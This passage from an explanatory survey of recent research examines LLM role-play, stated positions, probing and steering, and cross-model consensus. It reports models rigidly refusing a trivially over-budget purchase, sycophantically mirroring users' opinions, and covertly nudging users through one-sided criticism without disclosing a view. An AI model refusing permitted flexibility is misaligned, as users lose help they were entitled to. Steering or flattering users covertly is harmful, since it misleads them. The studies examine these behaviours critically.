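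Telling a model which method to reason with may not change its verdict. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked people and models whether to bend a stated policy in ten everyday situations. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92.3% would buy it. The models usually refused, so the researchers told four of them to reason as consequentialists (who judge an act by its results), deontologists (who judge it by duties and rules) or virtue ethicists.

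The models mostly kept to the policy under all three theories. As a consequentialist, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset that the instructions "were not respected". As a virtue ethicist, it refused because buying the flour would be "a minor breach of integrity". Under virtue ethics, GPT-4o's refusal rate differed significantly from people's in all but two of the tested variations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most flexible of the four models, but its rate still differed significantly in all but eight. The instruction made the models somewhat more lenient, but still far less lenient than people.

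The models did not necessarily ignore the theories. Consequentialism requires an estimate of the consequences, so a model that expects a friend to be upset over one cent can refuse and still be following the theory. The request also contained a competing constraint, the $10 limit, and companies train models to follow explicit limits. In the trolley dilemmas, by contrast, the question included the numbers of lives and there was usually no policy to break, so a utilitarian instruction could more easily change the answer.

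Telling the model to use an ethical theory had not changed its verdicts, but further training did. DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 human answers, with explanations, for one situation at a time. Its refusal rates had differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. After training, the gap was 15.9 points in the situation it had trained on and 23.6 points in others. One of its new reasons for buying the flour was "It's only a penny more". The model was evidently capable of the more flexible judgment, which the instruction alone had not produced.

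A model's reasons also seem to change more easily than its verdicts when the prompt doesn't impose an ethical theory. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the answers of five model families with and without extended reasoning. The verdict changed in 1 to 9% of scenarios, and the ethical theory the model named as its basis changed more often in every family. This may be partly because a model has only two verdicts to choose from but several theories.

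### Labels that resist new instructions

Some constraints replace a definition. A company might tell a model that "toxic" covers only attacks on people's race, religion or gender, even though the model learned a wider meaning in training. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how well nine mostly older models adapt when they label online messages. They first gave each model only the name of the category, then added definitions or worked examples.

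Extra instructions corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. They corrected 51.8% of the errors where the model had stated 60 to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those where it had stated more than 90%. An "error" here is a disagreement with the dataset's label, and some of those labels are debatable, so the model may have had the better answer in some of the cases that resisted correction.

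Still, when the researchers supplied a definition from a different dataset, the models changed 9 to 23% of their labels, depending on the definition. Narrow definitions made them flag too few messages and broad ones too many. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91%, so it didn't indicate that the definition was wrong for the task. Stated confidence applies to an answer given the instructions, and a user can't read it as support for the instructions themselves.

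A detailed role can also have little effect. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt, before the main experiment, to get a range of opinions on how to label difficult passages. Models were prompted to imitate particular experts, using the experts' own writing and doctoral dissertations, but the labels hardly varied from one imitated expert to another. Switching to a model from a different company produced much more variation, so the main experiment used models from different companies instead.

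### Reporting a view and stating one

When a chatbot moves from "most economists oppose rent control" to "I'd advise the city against it", it changes its register (how it presents a view) but not its position. Liu and Ren (2026) tried to measure the two separately in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*. They asked eight models 104 questions in five ways, including a neutral "what is your take?" and requests for mainstream expert opinion, the model's personal position and the range of existing views.

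One measure counted phrases such as "I think" as a share of all phrases that attribute a view to someone. The other used two language models to judge how many sentences committed the speaker to a view, whatever their wording. Both measures rose in all eight models when the request changed from expert opinion to personal position. The share of committed sentences rose by 9 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 55 in Gemma 3 27B. Asking for a map of views or for expert opinion reduced commitment to almost nothing.

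When answering the neutral question, most models used almost no first-person phrases, yet between 27 and 48% of their sentences took a position, so the two measures need to be kept separate. A user who looks only for "I think" would mistake these answers for neutral summaries. A user could also read too much into "I think", because a model can put it in front of a sentence without committing to anything new.

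It is harder to tell whether the position itself stayed the same. Liu and Ren labelled the overall stance of each reply as positive, negative, neutral or absent, and compared the labels across three of the five requests. Agreement was modest, at 0.22 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A move from "neutral" to "positive" counts as disagreement, and with one reply per request some of the differences are random, so these figures don't show that the models often reversed themselves. The comparison also left out the request for expert opinion, so it can't show whether a model's "personal" view differs from what it reports as the experts' view.

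### Does an expert role add knowledge?

Telling a model that it is a cardiologist adds no medical knowledge to its weights, but it could help the model use the knowledge already there, much as a question about a particular drug brings up facts that a general question about heart disease would not. If so, a model should answer questions better in a relevant expert role than in an irrelevant one.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert roles in nine open models on 27 sets of questions with known answers, from algebra to law. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of the sets. But in most sets, the models scored about the same whether the expert came from the right field, a related one or an unrelated one. On average, each step toward the right field added only 0.2 percentage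 points of accuracy. More specialized roles gained a little more, at 0.8 points per step.

Details unrelated to the questions sometimes mattered more. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour reduced accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The typical effect was smaller, since the researchers reported only the worst of 12 names or six colours each time. But because irrelevant details can change the score, a change in score does not prove that the model has drawn on an expert's knowledge.

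Other tests found that roles can make recall worse. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The shortest version lowered it least, to 68.0%. On separate open-ended tasks, long expert roles improved writing and the extraction of information from text but reduced scores in coding, mathematics and the humanities. The researchers argue that the extra instructions interfere with abilities from the first stage of training, such as recalling facts, but help with tasks that depend more on following instructions.

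Ordinary users are more likely to ask a chatbot for an explanation or advice than to give it a multiple-choice test. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without an expert role, and a second model scored the answers out of five. Roles chosen to fit each question raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. Answers written in a role were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms, which a judging model could easily mistake for expertise.

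Answers given in a role scored slightly higher overall than answers without one on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests to explain a concept (4.32 against 4.44). Someone describing chest pain may benefit from the more cautious manner of a chatbot acting as a cardiologist, even if the medical facts are the same. Someone who wants to know how higher interest rates bring down inflation will probably get a clearer answer without asking the chatbot to act as an economist.

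## Whether a model has a position of its own

A chatbot can argue for rent control while playing a tenants' lawyer and then, in a new conversation, advise a city against it. The advice may not be the model's real view either, because it also comes from a role, the helpful assistant that the model's training and system prompt describe.

### Two accounts

On the role-play account, a chatbot has no view behind its answers. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. Many characters could plausibly be speaking at the start of a conversation, and each new line narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply,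 the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", though they were writing mainly about base models.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) adapt the idea to finished chatbots. They argue that later training refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. Like a character in a novel, the Assistant can have steady opinions. They leave open whether anything behind the character has aims of its own.

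The rival account is that the model computes which side it favours whatever the request, and the request only determines how much this affects the reply. In the invented example used earlier, the odds against rent control are 4 to 1 without the lawyer constraint and 1 to 4 with it. On the role-play account, the 4 to 1 is just the result in a different context, whereas on the position account the network still computes something like it while writing the lawyer's "yes".

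The position account therefore predicts that the side a model picks when it has to choose will also influence its other replies. Researchers should be able to detect that side inside the network even when the reply doesn't show it, and altering the internal signal should alter some replies. If the model has only its current role, none of this should happen. But Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, point out that role-play views come in several versions and that their predictions are often unclear. A novelist can write a convincing speech for a character while keeping the narrator's opinion in mind, so an internal trace of the default answer would not refute the version that Marks and colleagues defend.

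The philosopher David Chalmers takes a middle position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and that these belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

### A forced choice, then other requests

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026). They gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. For each question they wrote two opposing one-sentence answers.

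The researchers first found each model's standing position by giving it the question and both answers six times, in varying order, and making it choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they made three other requests. The first asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In the hypothetical request, the user had "been asked" the question, leaned toward one side and wanted help thinking it through. In the advice request, the user faced the decision personally, for example whether to stand up now that the plane had landed.

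Every request came in two versions, one for each side. Two other language models scored how strongly each reply supported either side, from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the sign so that a positive score always meant support for the side the model had picked. Call the score *a* when the request or the user favours the model's side, and *b* when it favours the other side. Then:

own influence = (a + b) / 2

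request's influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that argues whatever it is told scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the request's influence is 4. A model that always defends its own side scores 4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the request's influence is 0.

In one real pair, the question was whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Claude Sonnet 5 picked "acceptable" in the forced choice. Its reply scored 1.5 when the user leaned toward "acceptable" and 2.0 when the user leaned the other way, so its own influence was 1.75 and the request's influence was −0.25. The model nudged both users toward the same answer, and nudged the one who disagreed slightly more.

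### Full obedience in argument, wide differences in advice

When the task was to argue a side, all six models did so almost perfectly. The request's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. In the hypothetical, the models diverged. These are the results for the policy questions:

| Model | Own influence | Request's influence | Strength of forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
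|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Adding and subtracting the first two columns recovers the average scores. Ministral's replies averaged about 3.3 when the user shared its side and −2.7 when the user didn't, so it mostly agreed with users. Grok's averaged 2.9 and 0.1. Because Grok nearly always reaches a verdict, the 0.1 means that it agreed with dissenting users on some questions and disagreed with them on others. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but it did so only on some questions, such as student debt, where all six of its replies began with "No" whichever way the user leaned.

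When the decision was the user's own, the request's influence fell by a further half point on average, while the influence of the model's own position stayed about the same. Models' own positions also had the least influence on policy questions. For all six models, that influence was more than four times as large on moral dilemmas as on policy.

In the table, Sonnet and Muse both declined to give a verdict in almost nine out of ten replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse has strong views that it withholds, while Sonnet has few strong views. The average strengths, 3.0 for Muse and 2.0 for Sonnet, are closer than those percentages suggest. Sonnet did pick sides, but its support was usually moderate rather than strong.

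Across all subjects, 31% of the hypothetical replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly. The rate was 46% when the user disagreed with the model's pick and 16% when they agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model stated no view as its own. Sonnet stated a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

The researchers call this covert steering, but the 85% includes replies that are barely covert. Grok's verdict is obvious in "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale", even though the reply doesn't present it as Grok's opinion. The label is also unconvincing for the exchange about a friend's rent, where Sonnet's reply to the doubter includes the words "My tentative take".

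A better example of hidden influence is Sonnet's advice on whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several. It told both users it would "pressure-test" their view. It then gave the user who preferred several repositories reasons to doubt that choice, and gave the user who preferred a single repository reasons to support it. Neither user could have noticed the slant without seeing the other reply.

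High own influence is not always a fault, since good advice sometimes ignores what the user would prefer to hear. For example, Sonnet advised both airline passengers to stay seated while the plane was taxiing because the seatbelt sign was still on.

### Reading a position inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high in one group of cases and low in the other. If the probe also sorts new cases correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

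Pradhan and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether it favoured the side the model had picked in the forced choice. They could do this only with Ministral, Muse and Qwen, the three open-weight models. Ministral followed the user's lean on policy questions almost perfectly, yet a probe identified Ministral's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. Probes fitted on one type of request also worked on the others, and those fitted on four subjects worked on the fifth.

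A probe shows only that information is present in the model. Steering tests whether the model uses that information by changing the activations while the model writes. The researchers took the average activations for prompts that agreed with the model's pick and subtracted the average for prompts that disagreed. Adding a multiple of this difference pushes the network toward "agree" or "disagree". They pushed against the model's own side by three times the gap between the two averages.

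In the hypothetical, Qwen's average score fell from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the side it had rejected. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's did not. A push of half the size had an intermediate effect, and an equally large push in a random direction did almost nothing. When the researchers steered only the conversations in which the user disagreed with the model's pick, the replies moved toward the user's view. But when the task was to argue against the model's own side, all three models still argued as instructed under the same push.

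The position account predicts this pattern, in which the signal is present in every type of request but affects only some of them. However, one control weakens the case, because deleting the direction from the activations, instead of pushing along it, left the replies unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the network storing the same information in several places. A very large push may also be able to control the replies through a route that the network doesn't normally depend on. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, so its half-strength results, which kept 96% of replies and moved the same way, are better evidence.

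### What a role leaves unchanged

Questions of fact allow a different test of the role-play account. If a role replaced everything else, a model playing Charles Darwin should treat the science of 1882 as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had two open-weight models play 15 historical characters. They fitted probes to distinguish plain true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an "aether".

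With only a system prompt, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified itself as the character every time, but the probe's readings hardly changed. Training it on 300 answers written in character raised the readings for the false claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When the researchers challenged the trained model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it defended those claims 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. More thorough character training raised the readings by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

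A role that a user imposes in a prompt seems to change what a model writes much more than what it represents as true, though training can change both. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true. Applying the result to rent control requires a further inference, because a verdict on policy isn't simply true or false. The finding is equally consistent with Marks and colleagues' account and with the view that the model has a position of its own, since a novelist who writes Darwin's dialogue still knows modern physics.

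### Traces of the framing itself

Framing also affects a model's internal activations. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two small models multiple-choice questions phrased as either "which option is correct?" or "which options are incorrect?". The answer key is the same, but the models didn't always get the same questions right under both phrasings. The researchers added a marker with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt and examined the activations at that point. Activations for the two framings were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle ones and less distinct toward the end.

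They then copied the marker's middle-layer activations from one version of a question into the other, without changing the text. On a set of reasoning questions, this raised the overlap between those GLM-4-9B answered correctly under each framing from 73% to 78%, but the overlap for Qwen-2.5-7B rose by only about one point. Copying in random numbers instead disrupted the replies. The model's internal record of the framing evidently affects its answers, though not by much in this test. Accuracy also rose under both framings, which suggests that the model was combining two readings of the question rather than switching from one framing to the other.

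Some of what a probe detects may just be the wording of the prompt. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) rewrote 653 messages about mild distress in several framings, such as a clinical note beginning "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty". Their probes predicted whether a model would read more into a message than the user had said, with 73 to 83% accuracy on framings not seen in training. A classifier that only counted the words in the prompts reached 89 to 94%.

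The probes for standing positions could have the same problem. Opposing political stances use different vocabulary, so a probe could learn which words go with the model's picks. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Pradhan and colleagues' probes worked across subjects that share few words, such as student debt and code reviews, and because steering changed the replies while the prompt stayed the same.

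### Does a forced choice reveal a position or create one?

All of Pradhan and colleagues' measurements depend on forced choice, a disputed method. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) notes that models favour certain option labels regardless of content. *GYROval* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether the format matters. In one study, answers to survey questions were close to random once researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The required length of an answer can also matter. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's choices in simulated nappy shopping responded more sharply to price when it had to answer in one word.

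Pradhan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using no option letters, varying the order and letting the models explain their choice. A model that chose at random would split its six answers to a question evenly in 31% of cases (20 of the 64 possible sequences). A model that always chose whichever side came first would also split them evenly if each side came first three times. Only 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question produced an even split, so the choices were far from arbitrary.

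A model may give a consistent answer only under pressure, so a more important test is whether its forced choices predict its replies to other requests. On policy questions, they clearly do for Grok. The effect is small but distinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Terra, and indistinguishable from zero for Muse. Muse also had the weakest probe results and hardly responded to steering, so the claim that it conceals strong political views rests mainly on the forced-choice question, which may have created much of the position it was meant to measure.

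### Positions that survive a change of user

Surveys that force a choice also leave out the user. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that such surveys record a "cornered" model's answer as if it were a preference. Their alternative, LLM-BIAS-BENCH, uses free conversation in Brazilian Portuguese. They tested 13 assistants on its 38 claims, which range from the legalization of abortion to the shape of the Earth.

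Another language model plays the user, who is neutral, in favour of the claim or against it. In one version, the user asks for the assistant's opinion and presses for an answer over five turns. In the other, the user debates the topic without asking for an opinion. A third model classifies which side the assistant's last reply supports. The assistant counts as having a position if it takes the same side with all three users, or with two of them while staying neutral or refusing with the third. If it agrees with both the supporter and the opponent, it counts as mirroring.

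| Share of the 38 topics | Position, when asked | Position, in debate | Mirroring, when asked | Mirroring, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 55% | 61% | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 55% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 61% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 21% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 11% | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 3% | 34% | 95% |

Across all 13 assistants, the median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued. The paper describes the rate in arguments as two to three times higher, but the medians give a factor of about 1.6. When asked directly, nearly all the large models told every user that homeopathy doesn't work, but most of them mirrored the user on euthanasia and online betting. In debate, some yielded to the user even on vaccines and evolution.

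A model that mirrors its users may still have a position of its own. Ministral followed its users' politics closely, but a probe could still detect which side it was on. The debating user also never asks for an opinion, so the judge has to infer one from what the assistant concedes, and a polite assistant concedes a lot in a debate. Single verdicts are also noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues repeated 148 conversations, 79% of the verdicts stayed the same. Each topic's label combines only two or three verdicts, so the totals are more reliable than any single label.

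A follow-up experiment measured how much harder an assistant is to sway when it already has a position. When an assistant had stayed neutral in a debate with a neutral user, a user who argued for one side won it over 84% of the time if a strong model played the user, and 77% of the time if a weak one did. When the assistant had taken a side in that debate, a user who argued against it changed its verdict 71% of the time with the strong model and 59% with the weak one. Having a position made an assistant harder to move and made the opponent's skill matter more. Most of the resistance came from Kimi K2 and the two Claude models, which changed their verdicts in only 6 to 27% of these cases. Llama 4 Maverick changed its verdict every time the strong model argued against it.

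## Which consensus default answers follow, and how closely

People who say that a chatbot returns to "the consensus" could mean any of five things. The first is expert opinion, the view of most specialists in a field, and the second is public opinion, the view of most people. The third is the training-data consensus, the view that dominates the text a model learned from. The fourth is whatever the human raters used in preference training approve of. The fifth is agreement among chatbots from different companies, whether or not any group of people agrees with them.

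Rent control is much more popular with the public than with economists. *Zohran Mamdani’s signature housing policy is widely loathed by economists. Here’s why* (Roytburg, 2025) cites a 2012 poll in which only 2% of leading economists thought that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing. In the poll on the Biden administration's proposed cap, 62% of economists agreed that it would substantially reduce the number of available apartments and 7% disagreed, according to *Fact Check Experts Pan President Biden’s National Rent Control Proposal*, published by NMHC, a housing-industry body. *Why Do People Demand Rent Control* describes a survey of 3,500 people in Germany, of whom 81% called rent control at least "rather good" and only 8% opposed it, and mentions similar results from the United States and Britain.

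The polls asked economists about the policy's effects but asked the public whether they approved of it, so the two groups may disagree less than these numbers suggest.

The other three are harder to determine. The training text presumably includes both economics textbooks and tenants' campaign leaflets, but companies rarely publish enough of it for anyone to count either. Raters judge replies rather than policies, and might prefer a reply that sets out both sides to a blunt "no", even if they oppose rent control themselves. If every chatbot gives the same qualified "no", they could all be following the economists, the text, or the raters. One answer isn't enough to tell which, so researchers need many questions on which they also know what some group of people thinks.

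### Economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models from five companies 885 propositions from the Clark Center's 2011–2026 polls of leading economists. For each proposition, the models had to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers checked whether each choice matched the panel's most common answer.

The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave the panel's most common answer 64.6% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45.2% of the time. If answers one step away also count, the range is 78 to 97%. Individual economists on the panel gave the most common answer only 52.4% of the time, even though their own votes helped decide what it was. Thirteen of the 15 models matched that answer more often than a typical panel member did.

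The models matched the direction of expert opinion better than its strength:

| Share of answers | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | not offered |

Because the models almost never choose "strongly agree", they rarely match the panel exactly when that is its most common answer, though this doesn't reduce their near matches. They chose "strongly disagree" about as often as the economists did, so they don't avoid strong answers in general. They also chose "uncertain" less often than the economists and stated higher average confidence (7.5 out of 10, against 5.8), so they weren't simply more cautious.

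The models' answers were, on average, further from the panel's favourite answer when the economists' votes were more spread out and when more of the economists were uncertain. Models also agreed less with the panel on recent polls, but most of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul allowed for these two factors. On some groups of disputed questions, mainly in finance and macroeconomics, the match rate fell below 40%.

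The scoring method causes part of this decline. If 40% of the economists on a panel agree with a proposition and 35% are uncertain, a model that answers "uncertain" is still marked wrong. Such questions have little consensus to follow, so a low score on them doesn't show that the model has followed some other group instead.

The models also agree with some economists more than others. All 15 matched members of the US panel more often than members of the European one. Of the five models tested formally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 3.2 percentage points. Thirteen models were slightly more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with another economist on the same question. All 15 were less likely to agree with economists who stated high confidence, probably because the most confident panelists often held minority views. The evidence on ideology is contradictory. Ten models leaned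 in their votes toward economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, but their explanations resembled those of a simulated interventionist more than those of a simulated free-marketeer.

The panel publishes its results, so the models' training data may include some of them. Gürdal and Torul tested this by comparing two older models' errors on polls from just before and just after the end of each model's training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error was 0.21 points higher on the later polls, on the five-point scale, as expected if it had relied on memorized results. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change detectably. A default answer that follows the experts could therefore come from training on their published answers, from working through similar arguments, or from both.

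The study's main limitation for this question is that it used only one prompt, which began "You are an expert academic economist." Because that role is a constraint, the study measures how well models reproduce economists' views when told to be economists, rather than their pure default answers. A plain question about rent control, with no role and no list of five answers, could produce something closer to public opinion, but the study didn't test this.

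### Settled science and a doubtful user

Default answers are easier to compare with expert opinion where nearly all specialists agree, and a sceptical user can test how firm those answers are. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions concerned established facts, and in others the user repeated a common myth. Cheon kept each question the same but made the user neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

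In these single exchanges, no model showed the expected sign of sycophancy, which is a retreat toward "scientists disagree" when the user expresses doubt. On climate change, the main test, a judging model gave the replies nearly full marks for stating the consensus at every level of user scepticism. Cheon therefore looked for subtler changes by counting phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two equal sides.

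Llama-3.1-8B became more assertive with sceptical users. It used consensus phrases roughly three times as often with the strongly sceptical user as with the neutral one, and a judge comparing pairs of replies found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B softened its tone but kept its position. Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed. Users who only expressed concern had almost no effect on any of the three models, so the changes in Llama and Qwen were caused by the user's doubt rather than by the user having any opinion.

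Vaccines were an exception. When a strongly sceptical user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama used slightly fewer consensus phrases than with a neutral user, whereas on climate myths it used more. Qwen did not show this reversal.

Longer conversations also changed the models' answers. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's score for statements of fact fell by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 3 and its score for rebutting myths rose by 0.50, while its average score barely changed. Mistral, which had seemed unaffected by doubt, became more assertive. Cheon had concluded from probes of Mistral's activations that it held its position mainly because it failed to detect the user's scepticism. If so, Mistral began to detect the scepticism when the pressure continued. These results are based on a small number of questions.

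All three are small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the chatbots most people use. The Brazilian conversations described earlier showed that larger assistants can also maintain their position on a scientific question, though some change it when the user argues.

### Agreement among models

In the economics study, pairs of models gave exactly the same answer 69.4% of the time, while pairs of economists agreed 39.1% of the time. Even the best model matched the panel's favourite answer less often than pairs of models matched each other. On the one-third of questions that divided the economists most, agreement was 61.0% between models and 31.2% between economists.

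Some of this comes from the models' narrower choice of labels. If each picked answers at random in the proportions in the table above, two models would agree about 44% of the time and two economists with an opinion about 28%. That difference could account for around half of the gap. The rest suggests that models share something beyond their knowledge of what economists think.

The best-known evidence for a shared default comes from requests with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests from real users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They used another model to convert each reply into a vector, a list of numbers, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

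When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. In the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, the replies seemed to form two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

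Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores of replies to the same request with those of replies to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) puts the scores for different requests at about 0.11. But any two people who answer the same question will use some of the same words, so the reanalysis made a stricter comparison, using pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

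Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it. In the original data, pairs of replies to the same request passed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the two-group description understated how uniform the example was. Of 750 new time metaphors from 15 models (some replies offered several), 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In replies from 43 of the original models, the river's share was 90.2%. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates how uniform replies usually are.

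Neither study shows whether the models' answers are more uniform than those of people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors from online workers but suspected that most of the submissions came from a language model.

Simple constraints made the replies more varied. With the most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and more replies were unclassifiable. Users who ask for something other than the default can get it more often, but may not get a wider range of ideas.

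One-word answers don't require a measure of similarity, because two answers either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, up to eight times each, in fresh conversations with no system prompt. Apart from the instruction to reply in one word, these conditions are much closer to a pure default than those in the economics study.

In 28 of the 96 categories, the models gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Dropping the one-word instruction made little difference in categories with a strong favourite, but it mattered more for names. The most common painter was Picasso in one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in free replies.

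Answers that departed from the consensus were also alike. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, the answer was mustard 91% of the time. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Models that companies had trained heavily as assistants tended to conform most. Parikh could switch off extended reasoning in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

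For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of what people say first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's. For example, only 31% of people named oak first when listing trees. The comparison is rough because most of these people were American students around 2004, and they were listing as many examples as they could.

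The results also show that different meanings of consensus can give different answers to a trivial question. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and more often gave Japan, France or Canada. A model has no home country, so there is no reason it should copy the students, but its most common answers clearly differ from theirs.

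Models also do not simply choose the most common word in written English. Among the words that models gave in each category, the favourite answer was the most common in written English in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet models asked for a vegetable answered "potato" only 4 times out of 828 and "carrot" 92% of the time. This rules out only a crude version of the idea that answers follow a consensus in the training data. A word's overall frequency differs from how often texts give it as an example of a vegetable, and "carrot" may well rank first by that measure.

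The census and the economics study both found that models from rival companies gave the same answers, on tasks as different as naming a tree and judging a housing policy. Checking a chatbot's verdict with two others therefore doesn't provide three independent opinions, and all three may share the same mistake.

### What raters approve

Preference training is supposed to move a model toward replies that people like, but people don't always like the same ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed about which reply in a pair was better, and on some pairs they split nearly evenly among all the options.

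Companies can't ask 25 people about every reply, so they often train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate a reply. Jiang and colleagues tested six reward models. The models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when raters disagreed and when replies were of similar quality. Some drop is unavoidable when replies are similar, since there is less difference to detect. But if a reward model consistently favours one of two replies that people like equally, training will push the default toward that reply even though no majority of raters preferred it.

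### Defaults with no human majority behind them

Most studies of uniformity compare models with people whom researchers recruited and instructed, and shared instructions can make people more alike too. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) instead used passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. They had 18 models rank the sentences of each document by importance and kept the top fifth.

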